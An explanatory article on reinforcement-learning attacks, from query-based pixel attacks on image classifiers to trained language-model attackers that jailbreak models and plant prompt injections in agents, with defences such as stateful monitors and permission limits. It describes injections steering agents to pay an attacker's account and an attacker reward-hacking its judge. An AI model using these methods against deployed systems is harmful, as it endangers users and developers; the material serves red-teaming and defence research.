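# Attacks that learn from reward feedback, and the defences that monitor and limit them

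## What is an attack that learns from reward?

In an attack that learns from reward, the attacker submits an input to a machine-learning system, gives the outcome a numerical score, and uses the score to choose the next input. The attacker does not need to understand how the system works. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial, error and reward, can automate the choice of inputs. Researchers have built such attackers against image classifiers, chatbots and AI agents (language models that use tools such as email or a browser to carry out tasks). Developers also build them to find weaknesses in their own products before release, a practice called red teaming.

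### One attack, step by step

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes to mislabel a picture of a truck. The attacker cannot inspect the classifier's internals, but can send it pictures and read the probabilities it returns. The classifier gives the original picture a 0.90 probability of being a truck. The attacker slightly changes a handful of pixel values, sends the picture again, and gets 0.87. A second change raises the probability to 0.88, so that change was a mistake. After dozens or hundreds of exchanges, the classifier's top answer becomes "ship", while a person still sees a truck.

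Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, automated an attack of this sort, and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits it closely. The *target* is the classifier. A *query* is one picture sent to the target, together with the answer it returns. The *state* is the information the attacker has at a given moment, which consists of the picture as altered so far and the latest probabilities. An *action* is one alteration, which in Domico and colleagues' set-up means choosing five of the image's values and shifting each by a small bounded amount. The *reward* is a number that measures how good the action was, in this case the drop in the target's confidence in the right answer, so the two shifts above have rewards of 0.03 and −0.01. An *episode* is the run of queries on one picture. It ends when the target misclassifies the picture or the attacker has used up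 the *query budget*, the number of queries available. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that chooses an action from the state.

Training adjusts the policy π to raise the expected total reward of an episode:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and the discount factor γ makes early reward worth slightly more than late reward (Domico and colleagues set it to 0.99). If $c_t$ is the target's confidence after step t, then $r_t = c_{t-1}-c_t$. With γ at 1, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is $c_0-c_T$, the overall fall in confidence. A trained policy may therefore accept a step that raises the target's confidence if that step sets up a larger fall later.

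At each step the attacker can *exploit*, repeating the kind of alteration that has worked best so far, or *explore*, trying something with an unknown effect. An attacker that exploits too much gets stuck on the first thing that works. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found this in two leading methods for training attackers against AI agents: once the attacker had one effective trick, it tended to reword that trick instead of finding others. Exploring also has a drawback, because every experiment uses a query. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, started their attack on each picture with some random alterations. The attack needed an average of 110 queries to succeed with one random start, 107 with five and 115 with twenty.

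The design of the reward made a much larger difference in the same experiments. Krone and colleagues define the reward as the logarithm of the highest wrong-class probability minus the logarithm of the right-class probability. This difference becomes positive when the target errs. The logarithms magnify small changes, and without them the average number of queries rose from 107 to 579.

Attacks on language models follow the same cycle. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four steps: propose candidates, score them against the target, select the promising ones, and update whatever produces the next batch. Human attackers follow this cycle too. Attackers differ mainly in what the update changes and how long the change lasts.

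### What carries over from one input to the next

Discussions of "adaptive" or "learning" attackers often run together four methods that have little in common over a long campaign.

Replaying a fixed list of inputs that worked elsewhere involves no learning, because the attacker ignores the target's responses. Developers of language-model defences have often tested against such lists, or against weak generic search, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences with methods that did adapt to the responses. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

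Random search uses the target's answers to decide which changes to keep. The Square Attack, a standard method against image classifiers, adds squares of random size and colour to a picture, keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, and stops when it makes one. Apart from a starting pattern chosen by its designers, the attack stores no information about which changes tend to work.

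An attack can use sophisticated reinforcement learning and still not improve from one input to the next, because it may start afresh on each. The attack of Krone and colleagues has one small network that proposes alterations and another that predicts their reward. It updates the first network 120 times for every query, so it extracts a good deal from each answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it needed a median of 50 queries where the Square Attack needed 67, and both succeeded on every picture. But it trains new networks for each picture and discards them afterwards, so nothing in the design would let it attack the last of the 9,498 test pictures with fewer queries than the first.

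Of these methods, only training one policy over many inputs improves over a campaign, because the network is kept from one input to the next. A *learned attack* is one that such a policy produces. He and colleagues describe the benefit as spreading the work of exploration over many tasks. What the policy learns can also carry over to new targets. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking language model whose last training target was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, then used it against GPT-6-Luna without further training. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 47.3% of test cases.

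Published comparisons often leave out the queries used in training. If training takes N queries and the policy then saves s queries on each input, the attacker breaks even only after N/s inputs. With a million training queries and 100 saved per input, that takes 10,000 inputs. Leaving out training also skews comparisons of success rates. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an untrained attacker, reports that the trained attacker of Yin and colleagues broke 42.6% of scenarios at its first attempt, while the stock text that the untrained attacker starts from broke 10.4%. This first-attempt gap reflects earlier training, and Yin and colleagues did not report how many queries that training took.

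It is also unclear how many real attackers use methods that learn from reward. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples on which the detector was uncertain. Attackers had made them with simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images. This evidence predates March 2025, so it is a weak guide to current practice.

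### What the attacker can see

How quickly an attacker learns depends on how much each answer reveals. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change all the pixels that increases the error fastest. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send queries. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they use the same interface as ordinary users. *Gray-box* access is anything in between, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its parameters.

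There are two kinds of black-box attack. *Score-based* attacks read the target's confidence values, as in the truck example. *Decision-based* attacks see only the final answer, so they can't detect a drop in confidence from 0.90 to 0.87 if the target returns "truck" both times. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) explains that decision-based attacks commonly start with a picture that the target already places in the wrong class. The attacker moves this picture step by step towards the truck, checking at each step that the label stays wrong, and measures progress by the remaining distance instead of by confidence. This works well enough that hiding the scores is not a sufficient defence. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, with or without scores.

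Attackers usually see only a language model's text or an agent's actions, so Yin and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's task and 0 if it does not. Against a strong target, nearly every attempt earns 0 and the learner gets almost no signal, which is called *reward sparsity*.

### How to count success

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal under a stated budget, and it depends heavily on that budget. Yin and colleagues sampled ten attacks for each of 560 test cases against GPT-5.6-Terra. Single attempts succeeded 18.3% of the time (ASR@1), while at least one of the ten succeeded in 45.0% of cases (ASR@10). If every case were equally easy, an 18.3% chance per attempt would give an ASR@10 of about 87%. The lower observed rate implies that successes are concentrated in vulnerable cases, while many other cases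 resist repeated attempts.

Query counts need the same care. Krone and colleagues follow the usual practice of capping the attacker at 10,000 queries and averaging over successful attacks only, so the average leaves out failed attacks that used many queries. The choice between median and mean can also reverse a ranking. Against one image model, ViT-B/16, their attack beat the Square Attack on the median (79 queries to 102) but lost on the mean (311 to 204), because a minority of pictures took it far more queries. Sending queries in batches of eight cut the number of calls to the target from 107 to 24, but raised the number of pictures sent to roughly 190. Batching therefore helps the attacker if the defender counts calls, but not if the defender counts pictures.

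The remaining measure is the size of the change. A *distortion budget*, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make, measured by a stated distance. Krone and colleagues mostly used the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest shift in any single pixel value, and on CIFAR-10 allowed 8/255 of the full range. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, so it grows with the number of pixels changed. An attacker can succeed more often by making larger changes. In the main result of Domico and colleagues, the trained attacker's success rate was 17 percentage points higher than the Square Attack's, but its average $\ell_2$ change was also larger, at 0.42 against 0.30. Text has no equally natural measure of distance, and work on language models mostly reports success rates and numbers of attempts.

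### Three kinds of target

An attack that tries to fool a fixed model, such as the truck classifier, is called *evasion*. The classifier's parameters don't change during the attack, so what the attacker learns about it remains true.

A language model or agent can also be fixed, but here the attacker wants to talk it into doing something. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce what its developer forbids. In a *prompt injection*, the user is innocent, and the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. He et al. explain that the two attacks need different defences. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing. An agent that stops work when it meets an injection thwarts the attacker but also fails its user, so a good defence must get the agent to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of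 the material.

When a system is still in training, the attacker aims to corrupt what it learns. NIST classes such attacks as *poisoning*. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment in which Behzadan and Munir corrupted a program's learning by altering its inputs while it learned the Atari game Pong. *Reward poisoning* alters the system's rewards so that it learns what the attacker wants. A system in training is a harder target for a learning attacker in at least one respect, because it changes as it trains and an action that worked early may have a different effect later.

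### Adapted and self-adaptive attacks

The word "adaptive" has two meanings in this literature. He et al. note that machine-learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security researchers use it for one who refines the attack through repeated contact with the target. Tsingenopoulos et al. offer clearer terms, in which a person designs an *adapted* attack around a known defence, while a *self-adaptive* attack automatically adjusts its own settings based on the target's responses.

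They compare an attack to a panel of knobs. Designing around a defence means adding a new knob, such as another way of varying the queries. Self-adaptation means finding the best settings for all the knobs while the attack runs. An attack can have either property without the other, and surviving a clever but badly tuned attack is weak evidence that a defence works. In 2023 Tsingenopoulos and colleagues judged that nobody could yet automate the invention of knobs. The distinction seems less clear now that some attackers are language models that read the target's responses and freely rewrite their attempts. Defences can also be self-adaptive, for instance by tuning their own sensitivity as queries arrive.

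### Where a defender can break the loop

A defender can try to detect a learning attack while it is running. The attacker usually bases each query on earlier ones, so the sequence has a pattern even when every query looks harmless alone. A *stateful monitor* evaluates each query together with earlier ones to detect that pattern.

The defender can also limit or falsify the feedback by withholding probabilities, refusing to answer, or practising *misdirection*, which means answering a suspected attack query with a false or useless response. Researchers disagree about misdirection. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) simulates a war game between an attacker and a defender, and requires the defender to answer truthfully because a real defender does not know who sent a query and should treat the sender as honest. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a hardened model also needs active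 defences, including misdirection. The disagreement is largely about how reliably the defender can identify attack queries, since every false alarm gives an honest user a wrong answer.

Limits on an agent's actions and an attacker's reward work even when the defender has not detected the attack. If an agent has no permission to send money, an attacker who wants a transfer cannot get a reward from it, however good the attacker's policy becomes.

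Finally, the defender can change the target, either by retraining it on attacks found through red teaming or by switching between models so that what the attacker has learned stops working. Ahmed and colleagues tested switching by answering each query with a model chosen at random from a set of up to six. Their attacker, which had gradient access, usually succeeded anyway because the models' gradients had too much in common. Retraining on attacks only slightly delayed it, but they point out that a delay may be enough when the attacker can make few queries.

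## How does an attacker learn from a classifier's answers?

If an attacker carries one policy from picture to picture, later attacks should succeed more often or need fewer queries. Domico and colleagues tested this with a score-based attack by training a policy on one set of pictures and then using it on another.

### The state, the action and the query

At step t the policy receives the state

$$s_t=(x_t,\;y,\;Z(x_t))$$

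where $x_t$ is the picture as altered so far, y is the right label, and $Z(x_t)$ is the list of probabilities that the target returned for that picture. The attacker knows y from looking at the picture. The policy then chooses an action, which names N of the picture's values and a shift for each:

$$a_t=\big((i_1,\delta_1),\dots,(i_N,\delta_N)\big),\qquad |\delta_j|\le\theta$$

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The main experiments set N to 5 and θ to 0.05. A policy that chose a shift for all 3,072 values at once would have far more freedom but would be much harder to learn.

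The attacker begins an episode by querying the target with the unaltered picture. Each action then uses one more query. The attacker applies the five shifts, sends the altered picture to the target and reads the new probabilities.

### Two reward designs

Let $f(x)=\ln Z_y(x)$, the logarithm of the probability that the target gives to the right label. The first version of the attack, Max Loss, pushes f down as far as it can within a fixed distortion budget ε. After each action the attacker measures the total change from the original picture $x_0$. If its $\ell_2$ size exceeds ε, the attacker scales the whole change back until it fits, which gives a candidate $\tilde x_t$. It keeps the candidate only if the target's confidence fell:

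$$x_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\tilde x_t & \text{if } f(\tilde x_t)<f(x_t)\\ x_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad r=f(x_t)-f(x_{t+1})$$

The simplified truck example earlier gave a bad change a small negative reward. Under Max Loss, the picture reverts after a bad change, so the reward is zero and the query is wasted. The rule also stops the policy from accepting a temporary setback to make a larger gain later.

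The second version, Min Norm, has no fixed budget. It puts the size of the change into the reward:

$$r=\big[f(x_t)-f(x_{t+1})\big]+c\,\big[\lVert x_t-x_0\rVert_2-\lVert x_{t+1}-x_0\rVert_2\big]$$

The first bracket is the drop in log confidence and the second is the reduction in distortion, which c weights relative to the first. The attacker keeps a candidate only if the same sum, computed for it, is positive. One equation in the paper applies c to the confidence term instead, but the form given here matches the paper's rule for keeping changes and its results, in which a larger c produced smaller changes and fewer successes.

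The Min Norm policy has a harder task than the Max Loss policy. Domico and colleagues point out that it must learn from the reward alone to keep distortion low, whereas Max Loss enforces the distortion limit at every step. The state may add to the difficulty because it contains the altered picture but not the original, so the policy cannot directly measure the distortion it is supposed to reduce.

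### An invented episode

Suppose the picture shows a frog and the attacker uses Max Loss with ε = 0.3. Each action shifts five previously unchanged values by the full 0.05, so each kept action adds 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125 to the squared distortion. The numbers below are invented.

| Query | Probability of "frog" | Attacker's decision | Reward | Distortion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.90 | – | – | 0 |
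| Action 1 | 0.84 | keep | 0.069 | 0.112 |
| Action 2 | 0.86 | discard | 0 | 0.112 |
| Action 3 | 0.63 | keep | 0.288 | 0.158 |
| Action 4 | 0.42 | keep | 0.405 | 0.194 |

After action 4 the target gives "cat" a probability of 0.47, so its top answer is wrong and the episode ends after five queries. The rewards add up to 0.762, which is ln(0.90/0.42). Actions 3 and 4 each cut the correct label's probability by 0.21, but action 4 earns a larger reward because the reward is logarithmic and action 4 removes a larger share of the remaining probability.

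Seven such actions would fit within the distortion limit of 0.3. An eighth would raise the distortion to 0.316, so the attacker would shrink every shift by about 5% to return to the limit. In the real experiments, successful Max Loss attacks on unseen pictures averaged 255 to 344 queries and ended almost exactly at the limit. The attacker therefore probably spends much of an episode at the limit, redistributing the distortion. Each new shift shrinks the old ones, and the attacker keeps it only if the combined change lowers the target's confidence.

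Min Norm would sometimes accept a proposal that Max Loss would discard. Suppose that after action 3 the policy proposes undoing the first five shifts, and that this raises the probability of "frog" from 0.630 to 0.632. Max Loss would discard the proposal because of that rise. With c at 0.1, the proposal worsens Min Norm's confidence term by 0.003 but improves its distortion term by 0.005, so Min Norm would accept it.

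### How the policy improves

An attacker could follow the rules above without learning anything, by picking its five values at random, and would often succeed. The learning happens in the network that picks the values.

Domico and colleagues train the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps and records every state, action and reward. A second network, the value function, predicts the remaining reward from each state. The *advantage*, A, is the reward that followed minus this prediction. PPO makes an action more likely in similar states if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. In the frog episode, actions 3 and 4 together earned 0.693. If the value function had predicted 0.50 just before action 3, that action's advantage would be about +0.19, and PPO would make it more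 likely.

To stop one lucky batch from distorting the policy, PPO maximises a clipped quantity:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.9,\,1.1)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

Once the new policy makes a good action 10% more likely than before, increasing its probability further brings no benefit in that update. This margin starts at 10% and shrinks to zero over the course of training.

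The attacker does not need the target's gradient. PPO computes gradients only for the attacker's own networks, and the only information it uses from the target is the probabilities the target returns. The attacker can apply what it learns from one picture to others because its policy network takes the picture as input, so what worked on one picture of a frog changes the values the network chooses for the next similar picture.

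### What training added

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The targets for each dataset were the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Training ran for 1,200 PPO updates with three random seeds, and the final tests used pictures that the policy had not trained on.

Success rates rose in every setting. For Max Loss, the average rise was 13.2% against VGG-16, 9.3% against ResNet-50 and 8.7% against ViT-B/16. Queries per successful attack fell by as much as 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 16.9% on SVHN. Those savings may slightly understate the improvement, because when a policy starts to succeed on harder pictures, its average includes some longer attacks. Min Norm's success rate rose less, by 5.1% to 9.7%, and it saved queries only against VGG-16.

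These gains are real but modest compared with what the attack could do untrained. After training, Max Loss succeeded on about 60% of pictures against VGG-16. Subtracting the gain suggests that it succeeded on roughly half before training. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from proposing small changes and keeping the ones that help, which random search also does.

The policy learned something general about each target, because its results on unseen pictures were close to those on its training pictures. It succeeded on 64% of both sets against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with 265 queries per success on the training pictures and 259 on the new ones. But every policy faced the same target in testing as in training, so these results don't show whether what it learned would work against a different target.

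The paper's first version, from March 2025, reported a 19.4% rise in success and a 53.2% fall in the median number of queries. It covered one target, and its policy shifted three values at a time by at most 0.01. An attack that moves in smaller steps needs more of them, so there are more queries to cut, which may explain part of the difference.

### The comparison with Square Attack

The main baseline was the random search that *Square Attack* (2019) introduced. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) describes its hand-designed parts. The search starts from a pattern of stripes, then places squares at uniformly random positions, with colours at the extremes of the allowed range, and shrinks them on a fixed schedule. It needs no training because its designers made these choices by hand.

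Domico and colleagues' headline result is that their trained attacker succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the Square Attack, with 31% fewer queries. This comes from a test against VGG-16 on SVHN, where Min Norm succeeded on 65% of pictures with 186 queries, and the Square Attack succeeded on 48% with 273. Min Norm also made larger changes to the pictures in that test. Max Loss allows a fairer comparison because it had the same limit of 0.3 on changes as the Square Attack. Against the same target, it succeeded on 60% of pictures with 255 queries per success, which reduces the advantage to 12 percentage points and the saving in queries to about 7%.

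Of the six tests, VGG-16 on SVHN also had the most favourable success rates. The results below are all for unseen pictures, at an average distortion of 0.30.

| Pictures and target | Success: Max Loss | Success: Square Attack | Queries: Max Loss | Queries: Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59% | 53% | 315 | 335 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64% | 61% | 259 | 350 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28% | 31% | 332 | 344 |
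| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45% | 48% | 285 | 263 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60% | 48% | 255 | 273 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32% | 29% | 344 | 262 |

The trained attacker had a higher success rate than the Square Attack in four of the six tests, but a lower one in the other two, including ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10. On average across the six tests, the trained attacker succeeded 48% of the time and needed 298 queries per success, compared with 45% and 305 for the Square Attack. This suggests that 1,200 rounds of training produced an attack slightly better than a good hand-designed one.

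Against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Min Norm needed an average of 103 queries per success, while the Square Attack needed 350. Min Norm's average distortion was 0.29. It succeeded less often (55% compared with 61%), and the query averages leave out failures, so the Square Attack's figure may include harder pictures. But those extra pictures would have needed an average of about 2,600 queries each to explain the whole gap, so some of the saving is probably real. Min Norm had no hard limit on distortion, though, and may have exceeded 0.30 on individual pictures.

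The two other baselines did worse than the Square Attack in almost every case. HopSkipJump, which uses only the target's labels, succeeded on 12% to 38% of pictures. Bandits, which estimates the target's gradient from queries, succeeded on 8% to 47%.

### Counting the training queries

The query counts in the table leave out training, and Domico and colleagues do not report how many queries it took.

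A rough estimate is still possible if one assumes that each of the 1,200 updates used 2,048 steps, the default in the team's software library. At one query per step, training would take about 2.46 million queries. Against VGG-16 on SVHN, the trained attacker uses 18 fewer queries per success (273 − 255), so it would need about 137,000 successful attacks to offset the queries used in training.

That calculation understates the trained attacker's saving because it leaves out the queries both attackers use on failed attempts. Suppose also that each failed attempt uses 1,000 queries before the attacker gives up. For every 100 pictures, the Square Attack then uses 48 × 273 + 52 × 1,000 = 65,104 queries to get 48 successes, or 1,356 per success. The trained attacker uses 60 × 255 + 40 × 1,000 = 55,300 queries to get 60 successes, or 922 per success. That saves 435 queries per success, and the break-even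 point falls to about 5,700 successes, or 9,400 pictures. A higher query limit on failed attempts would lower it further.

Both assumptions could be wrong by a large factor, but the calculation shows that an attacker who wants a handful of pictures misclassified has no reason to train a policy. Training might be worthwhile for someone who attacks the same target tens of thousands of times, provided the target doesn't change and is one on which training helps. Against ResNet-50 on SVHN, the Square Attack was better on both measures, so no number of attacks would justify the training.

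Domico and colleagues suggest two ways an attacker could train its policy without attracting attention. It could spread the queries over a long period, though the total would stay the same. Or it could train on a *surrogate*, a substitute model that it builds from known training data and can query freely. The policy would then have to work on a model it had never attacked. Domico and colleagues leave that kind of transfer to future work, but hypothesise that a trained policy could adapt to a new target faster than an untrained one.

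### Earlier attempts to reuse experience

Researchers had been working for several years on attacks that improve with experience when the first version of *Adversarial Agents* described this as something existing attacks could not offer. In *AutoAttacker*, Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen (2019) objected that other attacks discarded what they had learned before moving to the next picture. They trained one reinforcement-learning agent across pictures of handwritten digits. It fooled the target on 73.4% of pictures with an average of 55 queries, although it could shift each pixel value by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it had to produce a particular wrong answer, its success rate was 44%, falling to 6% when the limit was lowered to 0.3. A genetic algorithm from earlier work succeeded every time at 0.3, using 996 queries.

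The team called these results preliminary and explained what went wrong. The agent chose shifts for all 784 values of a picture at once, whereas standard control problems rarely involve more than 20. When its early attempts were too similar, the value network had little data for distinguishing good actions from bad ones, so the policy kept producing similar attempts and exploration stalled. One way to avoid this problem is to change only a few values per action, as Domico and colleagues did.

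*Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tests the same algorithm on one picture and across many, so the two kinds of learning can be compared. The attacker sees only labels. Its reward is 1/‖η‖ when the altered picture fools the target and −1/‖η‖ when it does not, where ‖η‖ is the largest shift in any value. A successful change of size 0.04 earns 25, and shrinking it to 0.02 earns 50. A failed change of size 0.04 earns −25, and enlarging it to 0.08 raises the reward to −12.5. The reward therefore pushes the attacker towards larger changes until it succeeds and towards smaller ones afterwards.

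The attack fooled a small ResNet every time when it trained a new policy for each CIFAR-10 picture, using up to 20,000 queries per picture. When it trained one policy across pictures and then sent a single altered picture with no further feedback, it fooled the same model about half the time. The comparison is loose because the size of the changes varied during the second experiment, but it suggests that earlier training can replace many queries and that some pictures still need feedback of their own. Huang and colleagues also found that the shared policy succeeded less often as training went on, because it was earning more reward by making smaller changes.

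In *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger benefit from training across pictures. Their agent adds noise to some patches of a picture and removes it from others. They trained it on 80% of the validation pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested it on the rest. Against a ResNet-50, the agent always succeeded and needed 169 queries on average, compared with 401 for the Square Attack. They did not report how many queries the training used.

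The figure of 169 queries is also hard to interpret. Before each step, the agent measures how sensitive the target is to noise in every patch, and a 224 × 224 pixel image contains 12,544 patches of the size used. If each measurement takes a query, a single step would need far more than 169, so the published count may exclude these measurements.

Yatsura and colleagues instead trained an attacker to search better, without teaching it where any target is weak. They kept the Square Attack but replaced its fixed schedule of square sizes with a small network that chooses the next size. The network receives only the share of the query budget already spent and a running average of how often recent changes helped. A second small network chooses the colours. Because the inputs contain so little information about any particular picture or model, what the networks learn applies widely. After training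 on one CIFAR-10 model with full access to its gradients, they improved the attack on many other models, and by up to 20% on other collections of pictures. This training needs no queries to the eventual target.

### Starting afresh on each picture

Krone and colleagues deliberately train new networks for each picture instead of reusing them. They argue that a black-box attack should normally treat pictures independently and use as few queries as possible on each, which an agent with a separate training phase does not do.

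Starting afresh for each picture simplifies the learning problem. Domico and colleagues' policy needs the picture as an input because it must act differently on a frog than on a ship. A policy used on only one picture doesn't need that input. In Krone and colleagues' attack, an action is a complete change to the picture, every episode lasts one step, and the network that predicts rewards has a single hidden layer of six units.

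On CIFAR-10, the attack needed 27% fewer queries on average than the Square Attack, and it required no prior training. The results on ImageNet were less clear. Against Inception-v3, a convolutional network, the new attack needed a median of 66 queries. The Square Attack needed only 31, because its starting stripes often came close to succeeding by themselves. On the hardest 5% of pictures, however, the new attack averaged 2,069 queries and the Square Attack 2,779. This makes sense because the new attack begins each picture with no knowledge. On an easy picture, a well-designed first guess can succeed before the new attack has learned much, but a hard picture gives it hundreds of answers to learn from.

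These numbers can't be compared directly with those of Domico and colleagues. Krone and colleagues' limit of 8/255 per value permits an $\ell_2$ change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, nearly six times the 0.3 that Domico and colleagues allowed. That difference probably explains most of the gap in the Square Attack's success rate, which was 100% in Krone and colleagues' experiments and 53% to 61% against Domico and colleagues' convolutional targets. Neither team compared its attack with the other's.

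### Experience from a surrogate

An attacker can also combine what it has learned from other pictures with what it learns from the current one. In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat each picture as a separate task and train a generator network to produce a promising change for any picture it receives. Training the generator on the target would take too many queries, so they trained it on a surrogate whose gradients they could compute.

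The surrogate and the generator both continue to learn during the attack. The attacker adjusts the surrogate until it reproduces the answers the target gave on earlier pictures, then tunes the generator on the adjusted surrogate. The attacker then starts an ordinary query-based attack from the generator's output, and uses the target's answers to adjust the surrogate again.

Starting the Square Attack from the generator on CIFAR-10 cut the average number of queries against one target from 227 to 40, and the reduction was more than fivefold on all four targets. The median fell to one, so the first altered picture fooled the target at least half the time. The attacker had an important advantage in these tests, because the surrogate and the target had learned from the same training pictures. Part of the gain comes from the similarity between the two models, and the comparison does not separate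 this from the gain due to experience with earlier pictures.

*BlackboxBench* (2023), which compared 29 query-based attacks under common conditions, ranked this method first among attacks that read the target's scores and the Square Attack first among random searches. Domico and colleagues therefore tested their policy against the top-ranked random search, but not against the top-ranked score-based attack. Their choice is defensible because neither the Square Attack nor their policy, in the experiments, needed a surrogate. But an attacker who can build a good surrogate has less reason to train on the target, and a defender who watches for long runs of related queries will see little of an attack that often succeeds on its first query.

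## How do learned attacks work against language models and agents?

An attacker can shift a pixel value by 0.05 and see an image classifier's confidence change slightly. Text can't be changed this gradually, because a prompt consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can swap one token for another but can't move partway between them. Changing a single word may leave a model's answer as it was or alter it completely, so one answer gives little indication of what to try next.

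Researchers first attacked language models by adapting the gradient methods that had worked on images. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses white-box access to estimate which token swaps would make a forbidden answer more likely, then tests the candidates. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 256,000 queries to optimise a 20-token suffix (500 steps of 512 queries each). They consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that write the text directly.

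In most recent work, the policy is a language model. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes the attack in the same terms as an attack on images. The state is the attacker's goal, the user's task and the text the attacker has written so far. The action is the next token. The episode ends when the text is complete, and the attacker sends it to the target and receives a reward only at that point. The policy has a head start over a network that alters pixels, because a language model can write fluent, plausible text before any attack training.

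### Deciding whether an attack worked

When the target is a classifier, the attacker only has to compare its label with the correct one. For a jailbreak, the attacker needs a judge, usually another model, to read the reply and decide whether it contains what the developer forbids. Against two of the defences they tested, Nasr and colleagues computed the reward from a harmfulness classifier and from the *perplexity* of the desired reply, which measures how unlikely the target is to produce that text. Perplexity lets the attacker reward attempts that get closer to the desired reply even if they fail, but computing it requires the target's token probabilities, which an ordinary chat user does not see.

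An attacker trained on a judge's scores learns whatever raises those scores, even if it isn't a real attack. This problem is known as *reward hacking*. In one experiment, the attacker had to make a model output a particular phrase. It soon learned that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked successful attacks by hand.

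Prompt injections are easier to judge. Most of the research uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments in which an agent handles email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. A program checks whether the agent carried out the planted task, such as paying the attacker's account, but this check returns only yes or no. Chen and colleagues explain that jailbreaking methods adapt poorly to prompt injection because they typically raise the probability that the target's reply opens with agreement, and an agent that agrees can still call the wrong tool or fill in the wrong address. Success may also depend on many correct steps in a row, with no reward until the last.

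### How the attacking model learns

Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker sends a candidate text to the defended system, reads the response and the score, reasons about both, and writes a new candidate. Each session has five of these rounds, and the highest score among them becomes the session's score. The attacker runs 32 sessions on each test case, for a total of 160 attempts. Training then adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely.

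Within a session, this attacker learns from what it has just tried, but it loses that information when the session ends. It also learns through lasting changes to its weights. The team gave it the methods section of the paper describing each defence, so the attack was both adapted to each defence and self-adaptive.

The attacker sometimes improved abruptly. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, its early attempts all failed and scored about the same. Midway through training, it came across a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited the details of the defence. Its scores against other defences rose more smoothly.

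The same team's search attack keeps a database of the best candidates so far, sorted by length and diversity, and shows a selection to the attacking language model, which writes eight new variations at a time. That model's weights never change. A second model grades each variation from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues added the grades because the search would have been reduced to guessing if it had recorded only success or failure. The database is specific to the case under attack, so the search must rebuild it for each new case.

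### Group-relative policy optimisation

The usual training method for attacking language models is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It closely resembles PPO, the method Domico and colleagues used against classifiers, but does without the value function. Instead it makes K attempts at the same task and compares each with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

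Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt i and $\hat A_i$ is its advantage. Suppose the attacker writes eight injections for one task, and one succeeds. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The successful injection has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each failed one has an advantage of (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. Training makes the successful injection much more likely and each failed one slightly less likely.

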